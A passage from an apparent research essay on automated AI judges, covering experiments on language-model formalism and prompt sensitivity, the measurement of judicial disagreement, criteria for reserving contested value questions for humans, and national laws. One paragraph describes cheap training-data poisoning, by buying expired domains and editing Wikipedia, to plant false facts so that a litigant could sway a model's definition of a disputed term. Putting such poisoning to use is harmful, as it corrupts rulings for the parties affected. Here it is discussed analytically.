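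Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy affected the human judges' decisions. They also found, at best, weak evidence that the law affected those decisions or that a rule constrained the judges more than a standard did. This weakens the argument that courts should keep human judges because they temper the law with mercy.

Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with newer models in *Silicon Formalism*. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard. Human judges had given inconsistent answers and occasionally made factual or legal mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School.

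The perfect score is stronger evidence of correct judging under the rule than under the standard. Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, but they concede that under a standard, a judge who departs from the obvious reading may be using discretion the law gives her. If the test is "the place of the accident", a judge who picks the other state is wrong, but if it is "the closest connection", she may have weighed the contacts differently. So the result is good evidence for automating questions like flight compensation, at least once someone has established the facts. It also suggests that GPT-4o's formalism was not peculiar to one older model, though it may not hold for every later model.

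### Either law or justice

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the conflict between rules and fairness more directly. In six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced the two considerations, but the models mostly did not. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice.

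The designer who writes an AI judge's instructions can end up deciding its cases. Suppose a repair shop gives customers fourteen days to report a fault, and Maya reports hers on the fifteenth because she was in hospital. A human judge might allow the extra day without abolishing the deadline. A program that behaved like the models in the experiments would reject her claim if it were told to "apply the law". If it were told to "do justice", it might accept her claim, but it might also give little weight to the deadline when the next customer had simply forgotten.

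Asking the models to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less formalist, though still far more rigid than people. Their formalism is therefore less fixed than Posner and Saran's failed attempts to reduce it suggested.

Requiring reasons and providing precedents, two familiar safeguards, had much less effect. Courts require judges to give reasons partly because it makes them think, and Katz cites research in which writing down a decision reduced people's bias. But Katz and Zamir found that both safeguards barely changed the models' decisions. In the war-crimes appeal, by contrast, precedent strongly affected GPT-4o. Perhaps precedent can add little in a short, clear case where models already follow the rule, while the appeal left more room for an earlier ruling to affect the outcome.

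Katz reports a related pattern in contract disputes on his research page, *AI and the Law*. When the other side faces real hardship, people sometimes waive their rights or even share the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as morally right as well as legally correct. A formalist judge can enforce a contract and still regret the result, but GPT-4o judged fairness itself by the contract alone.

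All three models in the Katz and Zamir experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released more capable ones. Greater capability may not fix the problem, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro also decided the car accident case in a strictly formalist way. But that case didn't require them to weigh a rule against fairness, so it is still unclear whether newer models balance the two better.

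### Change the wording or the model

Katz and Zamir also found that models varied much less than their human participants when deciding the same case repeatedly. This consistency does not guarantee that an automated tribunal will be predictable, because a model that always gives the same answer to a question may give a different one when the question is reworded.

Much of the evidence on how AI judges handle conflicts between values and rules comes from what legal scholars call generative interpretation. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) defines this as a language model taking over from a human judge the task of interpreting a contract, statute or other legal text. In 2024 an American appeal judge, Kevin Newsom, asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The answer did not decide the case, but he said he found it helpful.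 Supporters hope models can provide evidence of what words ordinarily mean, leaving judges fewer subjective choices.

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi found that language models' answers depended heavily on how he phrased the question, which model he asked and how he converted its output into a verdict. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), Andrew Coan and Harry Surden found similar sensitivity on constitutional questions. The models changed their answers when the researchers reworded the question, told them to use a different method of interpretation or offered counterarguments.

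Both studies predate the current models, and newer ones may well be steadier when someone merely rewords a question. But better software should not remove their sensitivity to the method of interpretation. Some lawyers read a constitution for what its words meant when people adopted them, and others think its meaning develops over time. A model that follows instructions ought to reach different results under the two methods. Someone has to choose the method, and that choice is often what the lawyers disagree about. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, likewise reject the idea that consulting a model removes a judge's discretion.

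The choice of model can matter just as much. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment on "efficient breach", which means breaking a contract to take a better offer and fully compensating the other side. In an invented example, a carpenter has promised a café ten tables for £2,000, and a hotel then offers him £3,500 for them. The café can buy similar tables elsewhere for £2,500. If the carpenter sells to the hotel and pays the café £500, the café is no worse off and he is £1,000 better off. Whether he should do this is a contested value question. Some lawyers see nothing wrong with the sale, while others think a promise should bind him even when he would make more money by breaking it.

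The researchers collected 158,388 such recommendations from five leading models. In the basic version, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. A model that advises a breach might still award damages correctly when ruling on one. But the gap between the two models, about 96 percentage points, is more than twice the gap that the sympathetic defendant produced among human judges. A court that bought one model instead of the other could be choosing a philosophy of contract without knowing it, and the choice would be harder to notice because each model is consistent.

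More recent work shows that users can also change a model's values by assigning it a role. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 leading models play jurors of different political views in controversial American criminal cases. Across 432,000 decisions, the assigned ideology strongly affected how severe the verdicts were. Emotional appeals by the defendant sometimes backfired, because the simulated jurors could take them as signs of guilt or inconsistency. Playing a juror is not the same task as deciding an appeal, but these results are a reason not to treat formalism as neutrality.

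Outsiders might also change a model's answers. At a panel covered in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?*, a speaker cited Google researchers who found that someone could plant a false fact in a model for as little as $60 by tampering with its training data. Their methods included buying expired web domains and editing Wikipedia entries in Slovak. A litigant could therefore afford to try to change how a model defines a disputed word such as "landscaping".

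### How fair an AI judge seems

A tribunal needs people to accept its rulings, even if it decides well. For *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2023), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia ran two experiments that asked members of the public to rate the fairness of proceedings before human and AI judges. People rated the human proceedings as fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when people could understand its decision. In some circumstances, people saw the AI proceeding as no less fair than a human one.

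People who preferred human judges did so mainly because they thought a human would reach a more accurate result and consider the case more thoroughly. Doubts about whether a machine would let the parties speak or understand their point of view mattered less. If that's right, public resistance could fall as AI judges improve, which is roughly what Vos and Briggs expect for routine cases.

These results are encouraging for a designer, but they measure only how fair a process seems. Katz and Zamir's models hardly changed their decisions when they were required to give reasons. A tribunal could therefore add a hearing and a well-written explanation and get higher fairness ratings, while its program still gives no weight to what Maya says about her stay in hospital. If she knew, she would have good reason to feel cheated. Before relying on a hearing to reassure the public, a designer should check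 that relevant statements made there can change the result.

Public confidence also seems to rest largely on accuracy, and for contested value questions it isn't clear what accuracy would be.

### What an AI judge's accuracy could mean

*Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) starts with baseball, where everyone accepts that a machine calls balls and strikes more accurately than human umpires, who get about 8% of these calls wrong. But people still disagree about which calls are correct. The written rule describes a three-dimensional zone over home plate, so a pitch that barely clips its edge is arguably a strike. Human umpires usually call such a pitch a ball, which is what players and fans expect. The league has to decide which zone it wants before anyone can measure the machine's accuracy.

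Courts have no central authority to settle which values are right, so Hasday looks for other ways to show that a machine is more accurate. One is to measure consequences. He cites a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which estimated that an algorithm deciding whom to jail before trial could reduce crime by 14.4% to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants as judges did, or reduce the jailing rate by 18.5% to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

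If both estimates are right, a city could have less crime, fewer people in jail who have not been convicted of anything, or some of each. The city can't choose based only on how accurately the algorithm predicts crime, because the choice also depends on how much crime must be prevented to justify a night in jail for someone who may be innocent. Hasday argues that such comparisons are hard to make in any area of law, including bail.

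He also proposes testing whether a machine matches the decisions of human appeal judges better than trial judges do. This seems sensible for legal questions that the appeal courts have settled. On a contested value question, the test measures agreement with whoever sits on the appeal court, so the score could fall after a few judges retire even if the machine has not changed.

Averaging the decisions of many judges has the same problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, who sentenced offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. The researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, which they describe as a conservative benchmark. An average can hide disagreement. If half the judges would impose four years because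 they care most about rehabilitation, and half would impose eight because they care most about punishment, the average is six. A model that gave a six-year sentence would get a perfect score, even though none of the judges would think that sentence was right.

Hasday's most mathematical argument for following the majority uses the Condorcet jury theorem, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose several judges each have a better-than-even chance of being right, and they make their mistakes independently. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. With three judges who are each right 60% of the time:

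- All three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).
- Exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4).
- The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With eleven such judges, the figure rises to about 75%.

By this argument, a program that reliably reproduced the majority view of qualified judges might be more accurate than a single judge. But the theorem also works in reverse. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right just 35.2% of the time. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer apart from the votes, which is reasonable when judges disagree about whether a mechanic replaced a part. In the New Zealand case, we could ask more judges and count how many favour the boy's bond with his father, but we would have no separate answer to check their votes against.

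Even if there is a right answer about the boy, a tester needs a way to find it that doesn't depend on the views in dispute, and neither side will accept the other's answer as the standard. In *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2023) make a related argument about the law as a whole, which is that what counts as a just law is contestable and changes over time, and that judges in common law countries help to make the law as well as apply it. They suggest that researchers would do better to automate some of the work of lawyers, whose success is easier to measure because they either convince people or don't.

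Testing is still useful. Katz's proposed framework has five measures: accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. In relocation cases, a tester could check whether a program reads the contact schedule correctly, gives the same answer twice, ignores the parents' race, and responds when the child's age changes from seven to fourteen. A program that fails those tests isn't fit to decide cases. But two programs could pass every test and still give different answers about which country the child should live in.

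Posner wants a human to decide when a case is that close. "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it," he told his audience in April. Kieffaber was content to let the machine decide. They disagree about who should answer for the result, and accuracy scores for either judge wouldn't resolve that.

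## Choosing which decisions to reserve

Posner wants a human to decide the close cases, but an automated tribunal has to identify those cases before anyone has decided them. A reservation therefore needs a criterion that someone can apply when a claim is filed. Six criteria are worth comparing, and each would send different people to a human judge. The law could reserve decisions by their subject, by what the parties stand to lose, by the kind of reasoning they require, by whether the ruling would make new law, by how often judges disagree about them, or by whether a party objects to an automated decision.

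### Subjects and stakes

The simplest way to reserve decisions is to list subjects. A statute might let only a human decide where a child lives, whether doctors may withdraw life support, or whether someone goes to prison. The court can usually tell at the start of a case whether a claim is on the list, and voters can see which decisions their representatives have kept for humans.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, finds a precedent for limiting delegation in American administrative law, under which Congress must be extremely explicit before an agency may decide a question of major importance. He suggests that some areas should perhaps be closed to delegation altogether. Caputo writes about AI governance, but courts could adopt a similar default and reserve major questions for humans unless the legislature has clearly assigned them to software.

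A list of subjects works badly when the subject of a case is a poor guide to the question it raises. If a broad list reserved all children's cases, two separated parents who disagree only about whether the Sunday handover should be at five or six would wait months for a judge. No list would include the £80 dispute about noise from a disabled child. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, gives the example of a plain breach-of-contract case in which the judge must decide whether a piece of evidence is too prejudicial to admit. That decision calls for discretion, but a list of subjects would not reserve it for a judge.

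Briggs looks at what a person stands to lose. He guesses that the average taxpayer would want a human judge if a dispute threatened their liberty, their home or their access to their children, or could lead to financial ruin or bankruptcy. Mistakes about these things are hard to undo, which is a reason for extra care whoever decides. A test based on stakes also covers cases that a list might omit, such as a service charge that has grown large enough to threaten someone's flat.

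But a case can have high stakes without raising any question of values. A £400,000 tax bill charged at a fixed rate may ruin a business owner, even though any accountant could check the calculation. The stakes also depend on who is paying, since a debt of £2,000 that is a nuisance to one person can be a catastrophe for another. The court might therefore have to examine the parties' finances before deciding whether a human judge should hear the case.

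### Vos's spectrum

Vos (2024), in *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, arranged decisions along a spectrum. At one end are broadly mechanical decisions, such as the amount of a pension or the damages for a personal injury. In the middle are complex legal questions, on which software may soon write in minutes a judgment that a human would need days or weeks to check. At the other end are the "peculiarly human" decisions: whether to take a child from its parents, whether to switch off a life support machine, whether provocation makes a murder less serious, and how far emotional mitigation should reduce a sentence. Vos thought these decisions depended on empathy and that most people would find it inconceivable to leave them to a machine.

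This spectrum doesn't rank cases by their stakes. Damages for someone who will never work again may be the most important payment of her life, and too small an award could ruin her. Briggs's list arguably reserves her case for a human judge, while Vos puts it at the mechanical end. Cases at the other end seem easy to classify because they combine grave stakes with open-ended reasoning. The spectrum helps less when a case has only one of the two.

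Vos names three factors that should determine which decisions to reserve for humans: public confidence in the technology, the higher cost of humans, and ethics or fundamental rights. The first two could shift more decisions to machines every year, even if the decisions themselves don't change.

Vos (2025) softened his position slightly in a speech at Durham University six months later, calling his earlier claim that people would never accept machines for decisions at the far end "perhaps too unequivocal". He now accepted that some people might prefer a machine to take the emotion out of a decision about custody or the end of a life. He recalled school debates in which most people thought the public would never accept speed cameras. A legislature could reasonably follow public opinion when choosing which decisions to reserve, but it would then need to revisit that choice as opinion changed.

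### Discretion, open standards and new law

Courts could also reserve any decision for which the law gives the judge discretion or an open standard. Vos points out that such decisions often have no single right answer. His examples are sentencing and "relief from sanctions", in which an English court decides whether to excuse a party who has broken a procedural rule. An appeal court doesn't overturn such a decision just because it would have reached a different one.

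Ehrlich makes much the same distinction. In most cases, he says, a skilled analyst who knows the facts can work out the answer from established rules. In the rest, the rules contain a conflict of values that legal analysis alone can't settle.

This criterion comes close to the definition of a contested value question, but it covers far too many cases. Maya's laptop claim falls under it because the law requires "reasonable care and skill". If the shop had fitted the wrong battery and the laptop had caught fire, no judge would call the work reasonable, yet the case would still be reserved because the law uses that word. Similar words appear throughout consumer, employment and housing law, so the machine might decide little more than fixed debts and parking charges.

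A reservation based on novelty would be much narrower. It would apply when the tribunal has to answer a legal question that no higher court has answered, so that its ruling would in effect make law. Vos fears that machines would stop the law developing, and also asks what happens when two of them reach opposite answers, since experiments have shown that machines can give equally compelling reasons for either result. It makes sense for a human court to answer a new question first when one program's answer may govern thousands of later claims. This would also add little work for human judges because, once a higher court has ruled, similar cases can go back to the machine.

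A novelty criterion would not reserve the New Zealand case for a judge, though, because the welfare standard is old and a ruling about one seven-year-old does not settle what is best for the next. The criterion should also cover only questions of law that are likely to come up again. Every case is new in some detail, and a debtor playing for time could otherwise always find one to cite.

### How often two judges would disagree

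A court could also find out which questions divide people by asking them. It would give the same file to a panel of judges, have them decide separately, and count the results. If a share *p* of them decide one way, the probability that two judges drawn at random would differ is about:

2*p*(1 − *p*)

The first judge might decide one way and the second the other, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or the reverse, which has the same probability. If 12 judges would let the mother move and 8 would not, the result is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. A 19 to 1 split gives 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. The maximum is 0.5, when the judges split evenly. (The formula is approximate because nobody can draw the same judge twice. Allowing for that raises the two figures to about 0.51 and 0.10.)

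Twenty judges give only a rough estimate. If they split 19 to 1, the share of the whole profession that agrees with the majority could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 99%. The probability that two randomly chosen judges would disagree could then be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.36. A designer should therefore test several similar files before moving a whole class of cases.

Ordinary court records can't replace this exercise, because two trial judges almost never decide the same case. Fischman, in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, imagines two judges who each find for the plaintiff half the time. They might agree in every case or in none. In his second example, US Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas voted in a liberal direction 29% of the time between 2000 and 2009, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg did so 62% of the time. From those rates alone, one can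 infer only that they disagreed in between 33% and 91% of cases.

*Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) applies similar reasoning to asylum cases in American immigration courts. In New York City, the lowest possible rate of agreement ranged from about 33% for one judge to more than 50% for another. The real rates are probably higher, because they would be this low only if a judge weighed the unrecorded details of a case differently from her colleagues, which the paper describes as unlikely.

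Records can still help identify which files to test. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) looks for combinations of facts that predict disagreement between particular judges. For example, when a defendant was charged with both family assault and a new offence committed on pretrial release, two of the judges disagreed in 85% of the matching cases. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes training a separate model, or "virtual judge", on past sentences from each region, such as Beijing or Shanghai, then giving all the models the same cases and measuring how far their predicted sentences differ. This is cheaper than assembling a panel, but the predictions may also differ because regions record their cases differently.

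The main weakness of measured disagreement is that judges can agree and all be wrong. Fischman imagines a court whose two judges decide every case incorrectly in the same way. They are perfectly consistent, and adding a third judge who is always right would make the court look less consistent. Similarly, twenty judges who own their homes might easily agree about what a landlord can reasonably expect of a tenant. A contested value question is one that divides informed people, who need not be judges, so the panel could include lay tribunal members and people who advise tenants and landlords.

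### Separating values from facts and rules

Judges can also disagree for reasons unrelated to values. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) sorts the sources of split votes at the European Court of Human Rights into unclear case law, complicated facts, and social or political controversies for which the law has no precise answer. Only the last is clearly about values.

A court could separate them by testing a file in three stages, with a new panel each time so that nobody defends an earlier answer. The first panel gets the raw file. The second gets the same case with a settled account of what happened, and the third also gets a statement of the rule as the higher courts have interpreted it. The results below are invented and assume twenty judges at each stage.

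| What the panel receives | Flight delay | Rent arrears |
|---|---|---|
| Raw file | 12 to 8 (0.48) | 12 to 8 (0.48) |
| Settled facts | 15 to 5 (0.375) | 13 to 7 (0.455) |
| Settled facts and rule | 19 to 1 (0.095) | 13 to 7 (0.455) |

The two cases look equally divisive at first. In the flight case, however, the judges were mostly disagreeing about whether a bird or a missing crew had delayed the plane, and about what the higher court had said on bird strikes. The tenant's case still divides them once they have the same facts and the same rule. (The change from 12 to 13 means nothing in panels this small.)

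*What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026) found a similar contrast outside law. Three of its authors relabelled 50 examples on which language models had split when checking retellings of real events. Where the models had split over whether a retelling distorted the facts, the three people agreed unanimously in four out of ten cases. Where the models had split over whether a distortion was legitimate, the people agreed unanimously in only one out of ten, and their overall agreement was slightly worse than chance. The study is tiny, but it suggests that settling what happened may do little to settle whether it was acceptable.

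Some of the remaining disagreement may still come from carelessness, or from different predictions about matters such as how well a boy will cope with a move. Giving some judges a disguised version of the same file a few months later would show how often they contradict themselves. The court must also state the rule carefully. If an official writes that a tenant's disability "normally outweighs" the landlord's loss, and no higher court has said so, the official has settled the value question and the panel will appear to agree.

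### Consent and the one-way rule

The last criterion leaves the choice to the parties. A human decides unless both sides agree to use the machine, whatever method the tribunal uses to get their agreement. This respects the differences of opinion that Vos noticed, and nobody has to define a value question. But it lets a debtor insist on a judge just to delay paying, and it ignores anyone who isn't a party. For example, both parents might accept a machine's ruling to avoid a year's wait, even though the boy whose home is at stake hasn't agreed to it.

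Some governments instead protect individuals by allowing a machine to grant a claim but not to refuse it. Scotland's benefits system follows this rule, according to mygov.scot's *Automated decision making*. When a parent applies for the Scottish Child Payment, software checks the criteria and makes the award if she meets them. If she doesn't, a case worker assesses the application.

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) uses a similar rule for one stage of its process. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a tool that approves eligibility for routine visitor record applications and never refuses an application or recommends refusal. An officer then does the security checks and makes the final decision. Software also made the final approval under a temporary scheme for emergency travel from Ukraine, according to the Government of Canada's *Uses of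 technology across the department*.

The rule suits claims against the state because wrongly refusing a payment may leave a family without food, which is much worse than losing a little public money by wrongly granting one. However, people who receive money by mistake are unlikely to appeal, so officials would have to look for those errors themselves.

Once software has approved the easy applications, the officer who handles the rest knows that they failed some test, and this may bias the officer against them. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* quotes a lawyer who cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. She argues that when software flags a file as high-risk, officers tend to look for reasons to refuse it. This is one lawyer's account, and Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada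 (IRCC) replies that its tools do not make or alter decisions. IRCC also says that officers go on to approve most of the visitor record applications that the tool does not approve.

The one-way rule fails when a grant to one person takes something from another. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes software for humanitarian aid that may put families in a queue for human review but may not reject any. Suppose there is food for 60 families and 100 are in the queue. The software has rejected nobody, but if the reviewer follows its order, the last 40 families get nothing.

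In a private dispute, a decision for one side is always a decision against the other. An order that gives Maya £300 takes £300 from the shop. If software could grant claims but not refuse them, it could evict a tenant immediately, while a tenant with a perfect defence would have to wait for a judge. Reversing the rule would favour people who don't pay their debts. A one-way scheme could still work if a company consented to it. An airline, for example, might agree to accept any award that software makes against it and leave passengers free to ask for a judge.

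### Five cases under six criteria

The following cases are invented, as are the votes and the laws where they differ from those already described.

- A passenger arrives four hours late and claims €250. The airline blames a bird, and a higher court has already ruled on bird strikes. Both sides accept the machine.
- A landlord wants to evict a disabled tenant who owes £2,400 after a delay in her benefits. The court may postpone the eviction if that is reasonable. She wants a judge.
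- The mother wants to take her son to New Zealand. Both parents accept the machine because it is faster.
- A man challenges a £200 fine for a "grossly offensive" post mocking a religious procession. Courts have applied that phrase for years. He wants a judge.
- A woman claims £500 from a neighbour whose doorbell camera has software that guessed from her walk that she was ill. The test is whether she had a "reasonable expectation" of privacy, and no court has ruled on guesses drawn from lawful footage. Both accept the machine.

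The subject list in this example covers children's homes, life support, deportation and prison. After the court has settled the facts and the rule, the disagreement test reserves a case if the probability that two judges differ is at least 0.32, which corresponds to a 16 to 4 split.

| Criterion | Flight delay | Rent arrears | Relocation | Speech fine | Privacy claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject list | Machine | Machine | Human | Machine | Machine |
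| Stakes | Machine | Human (home) | Human (child) | Machine | Machine |
| Type of reasoning | Machine | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Novelty | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Human |
| Measured disagreement | Machine (19–1, 0.095) | Human (13–7, 0.455) | Human (12–8, 0.48) | Human (11–9, 0.495) | Machine (18–2, 0.18) |
| Lack of consent | Machine | Human | Machine | Human | Machine |

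The flight delay is the only case for which every criterion gives the same result. The speech fine divides the judges more evenly than any other case, but reserving cases by their stakes would leave it to the machine, because £200 would ruin very few people. The one-way rule could apply because the claim is against the state, in which case software could cancel the fine but not uphold it. However, the people mocked in the post also have an interest, and cancelling such fines automatically would favour free speech over that interest.

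The privacy claim shows why agreement among judges isn't always enough to justify automation. Eighteen of the twenty judges agree, but perhaps only because nobody has yet argued the other side properly. A criterion based on the type of reasoning would reserve all four cases that seem to need a human, but it would also reserve the case of Maya's laptop, which doesn't seem to need one.

### If every case involves values

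Many legal theorists would reject sorting cases this way. Fischman sets out three positions. Rule sceptics, including many legal realists, hold that rules seldom determine the result, so judges have wide discretion. H. L. A. Hart, writing in 1961, thought the law was clear in most cases and indeterminate in some. Ronald Dworkin held that the law always determines an answer, even if judges don't always follow it.

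Hart's best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, which falls within the core of settled meaning of "vehicle". Roller skates fall in the "penumbra", where the word's meaning doesn't settle the case and the judge has to choose. One simple way to divide the work would be to give core cases to machines and penumbral cases to humans.

Dworkin thought judges decide cases partly by the moral principles behind the rules, even when the wording is clear. His example was a New York case from 1889 in which a grandson had murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. The statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let the grandson profit from his own wrong. If a principle can override a clear rule, a judge who awards €250 for a late flight has also decided, perhaps without noticing, that no principle overrides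 the rule in that case.

Dworkin's argument is a good one against reserving "all decisions that involve values", since that might cover every decision. It is much weaker against reserving only decisions that involve contested values. The €250 may well be based on a principle, but informed people don't disagree about it in an ordinary delay.

Hart's distinction between core and penumbra doesn't quite fit either. Whether a bird strike is "extraordinary" was once in the penumbra, but the airlines and passengers could have accepted either answer. A statute that required eviction after three months' arrears, whatever the reason, would put the disabled tenant's case clearly in the core. People might disagree bitterly about that law, but the legislature would already have made the choice.

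A designer can act on a 12 to 8 split among judges without deciding between Hart and Dworkin, because a program that copies the majority has a problem on either view. If the law requires one answer, as Dworkin believed, at least eight of the twenty judges are wrong. The program may have copied the wrong side, and the judges who disagree have no shared way to check. If the law allows both answers, as Hart would say of some cases, possibly none of the judges is wrong, but the program has made a choice for everybody that the law left open. Fischman shows that we can't tell from votes alone which is the case.

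The realists' objection is harder to answer. Fischman notes that many realists thought judges' rulings followed predictable patterns even though the rules were largely indeterminate. If so, a 19 to 1 vote might reflect the judges' similar backgrounds more than the law, and automating the result would preserve their outlook. Using a more varied panel and repeating the test every few years would help, but neither would prove that the judges' shared view should be preserved.

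None of the criteria will reliably identify a case like the grandson's in advance, because it looks routine until someone reads the facts. Ehrlich observes that human judges often avoid an unacceptable result quietly, by finding an ambiguity in the statute or a difference from the precedent. A formalist would tell them to leave the problem to the legislature. A court that wants judges to remain able to avoid such results needs a way to spot these questions in ordinary files.

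### A combination and its costs

The most defensible reservation would use several of the criteria, in this order:

1. Only a human may decide the subjects on a short list: where a child lives, whether life support ends, whether someone loses their liberty, and whether someone loses their home when the law leaves the court a choice. The parties cannot waive this.
2. Only a human may answer a recurring question of law that no higher court has answered. The reservation ends once a higher court rules.
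3. In other cases, a human decides if the law gives the judge discretion or an open standard and a panel with settled facts and rules splits 16 to 4 or more evenly. The parties may agree to use the machine if nobody else's interests are at stake.
4. The machine decides everything else, even if one side objects, with a right of appeal to a human.

Briggs's stakes help determine what goes on the list, but they aren't enough to reserve a case. The tax debtor facing ruin over a calculation gets a human judge only on appeal. Anyone who thinks the state owes such a debtor a human hearing from the start will want a longer list.

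Under this scheme a human would hear the tenant's case, the relocation case, the speech fine and the privacy claim. The machine would decide the flight delay case, and also Maya's claim if a panel agreed about laptops like hers.

The illustrative court has 10,000 claims and 20,000 hours of judges' time a year. Suppose 300 claims are on the list, 50 raise new questions of law, and 3,000 others involve open standards or discretion, of which 600 belong to types that split the panels. Judges would hear 950 cases, which takes 9,500 hours at ten hours each. Testing 40 files a year, with twenty judges spending two hours on each, takes another 1,600. That leaves 8,900 hours for appeals and audits. If the law instead reserved every case involving open standards or discretion, judges would have just under six hours for each of 3,350 cases and no time left for appeals.

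The 16 to 4 threshold is itself a value choice. It lets a machine decide some questions on which nearly one judge in five would have decided the other way. A lower threshold would give more people a judge but make all of them wait longer, so the legislature should set the threshold openly rather than leave it to whoever configures the software.

The list also makes parents wait for a judge even when both would prefer a quick ruling from a machine, because the law is protecting a child who can't consent to that.

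The least visible drawback concerns the 2,400 open-standard cases that the machine decides. If one judge in twenty would have decided them differently, about 120 people a year lose a case they might have won by drawing an unusual judge. Those people have no strong claim to that luck, but there would also be less of the disagreement that higher courts learn from. Sending one in twenty of these cases to a human judge would take 1,200 of the 8,900 spare hours.

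## Writing the reservation into law

A legislature that wanted to reserve only contested value questions for human judges would find few laws to copy. Italy, China and Brazil reserve all judging for humans, and India may follow. Germany and France bar machines from certain kinds of reasoning, while European data protection and AI law sets general limits that also apply to courts. Most of these texts have an easily found rule on human decision-makers, but it is harder to tell who can change that rule and what happens to a ruling that breaks it.

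### Reserving all judging

Article 15 of Italy's Law 132, enacted in September 2025, reserves for the magistrate every decision about what the law means and how it applies, about facts and evidence, and about what to order (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). It therefore reserves a passenger's claim to €250 for a late flight as firmly as a dispute over where a child lives. On its wording, the article doesn't cover private arbitrators, because they are not magistrates. Article 14 sets a similar rule for government agencies. Software may support an official, but the official keeps the power to decide and sole responsibility for the result.

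China's version is older and rests on judicial policy rather than statute. *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Supreme People's Court, 2022) has applied nationwide since December 2022. It bars AI from replacing judges, however far the technology advances, and allows judges to use AI output only as a reference. But the policy also promotes AI. *AI assistance to boost efficiency of judicial sector* (Cao, 2022) reported that the court wanted a competent AI system for the judicial sector by 2025.

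Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) oversees the administration of the country's courts. Its *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) bars judges from using generative AI to decide cases autonomously, without their own guidance, interpretation, checking and review. It also bans some tools outright, including any that rank people by their behaviour or social situation to assess the merits of their claims or testimony.

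Among the texts that reserve all judging for humans, an annex to the resolution comes closest to singling out questions of value. A tool that analyses past decisions to help a judge decide counts as low-risk only if it does not morally evaluate evidence or people's conduct. A tool that concludes how the law applies to particular facts counts as high-risk. The court must then audit it regularly and publish an assessment of its impact, and judges may not use a private outside chatbot for the task. However, the annex only sorts tools by the safeguards they need, and a judge remains responsible for the ruling in either case.

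India has so far published only draft rules. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would forbid courts and tribunals from making any judgment, order, or finding of fact or law through an algorithm alone. The court issued the draft on 3 June and later extended the deadline for comments to 15 July. Like the Chinese policy, the draft also encourages the use of AI, by requiring courts to presume in favour of responsible adoption and to give written reasons for refusing a tool.

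The great advantage of these rules is that nobody has to define a value question. But they don't allow an automated tribunal at all, even for the flight claims that could be left to a machine under almost any criterion. A designer can still learn from how the rules deal with change and enforcement.

### Who can lift an absolute rule

Under the Indian draft, the bans are "absolute and non-derogable", and no authority may relax them for a particular court or system. But if another law conflicts with the regulations, the other law prevails, so an ordinary statute could authorise a machine judge. Each High Court's chief justice would also choose when the regulations, or any part of them, take effect in the courts below, and could keep the bans from applying there by never setting a date for them.

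The CNJ can replace its resolution with another, as it did with its 2020 rules on AI. A national committee reviews the high-risk categories at least once a year and can reclassify a particular tool if it publishes its reasons. The committee's judges, council members and council staff can vote, while its representatives of lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society can only speak. The council's full membership can overturn the committee's decisions, but the people whose cases the tools affect have no vote at either stage.

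Brazilian lawyers have also questioned the form of the rule. Spohr and Fontanela (2025), in *Uso da inteligência artificial pelo Poder Judiciário e a legalidade da Resolução*, examine whether the council may regulate generative AI in the courts by resolution without breaching the principle of legality. *Inteligência artificial e a Resolução CNJ 615/2025* proposes a more durable form, a new fundamental right to a "reservation of humanity" that would confine AI to supporting legal reasoning.

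In China, the court that issued the policy can presumably withdraw it. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government classifies the policy as guidance and notes that China has no law specifically on AI in criminal proceedings.

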